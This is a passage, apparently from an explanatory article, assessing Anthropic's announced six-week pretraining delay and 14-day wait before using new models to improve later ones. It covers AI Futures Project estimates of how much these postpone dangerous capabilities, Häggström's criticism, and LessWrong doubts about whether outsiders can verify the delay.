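The benefit may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. On that estimate, each week without pretraining postpones them by less than half a day, because other research continues.

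Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if the company keeps to it throughout a period of rapid progress. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes for a future law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians, and the model's ranges are very wide. The AI Futures Project favours a much longer pause.

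Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that the six-week delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. A bandwidth limit would have been a poor way to verify the delay, because a cap tight enough to block pretraining would also have held up any smaller training experiments that needed more than one pod.
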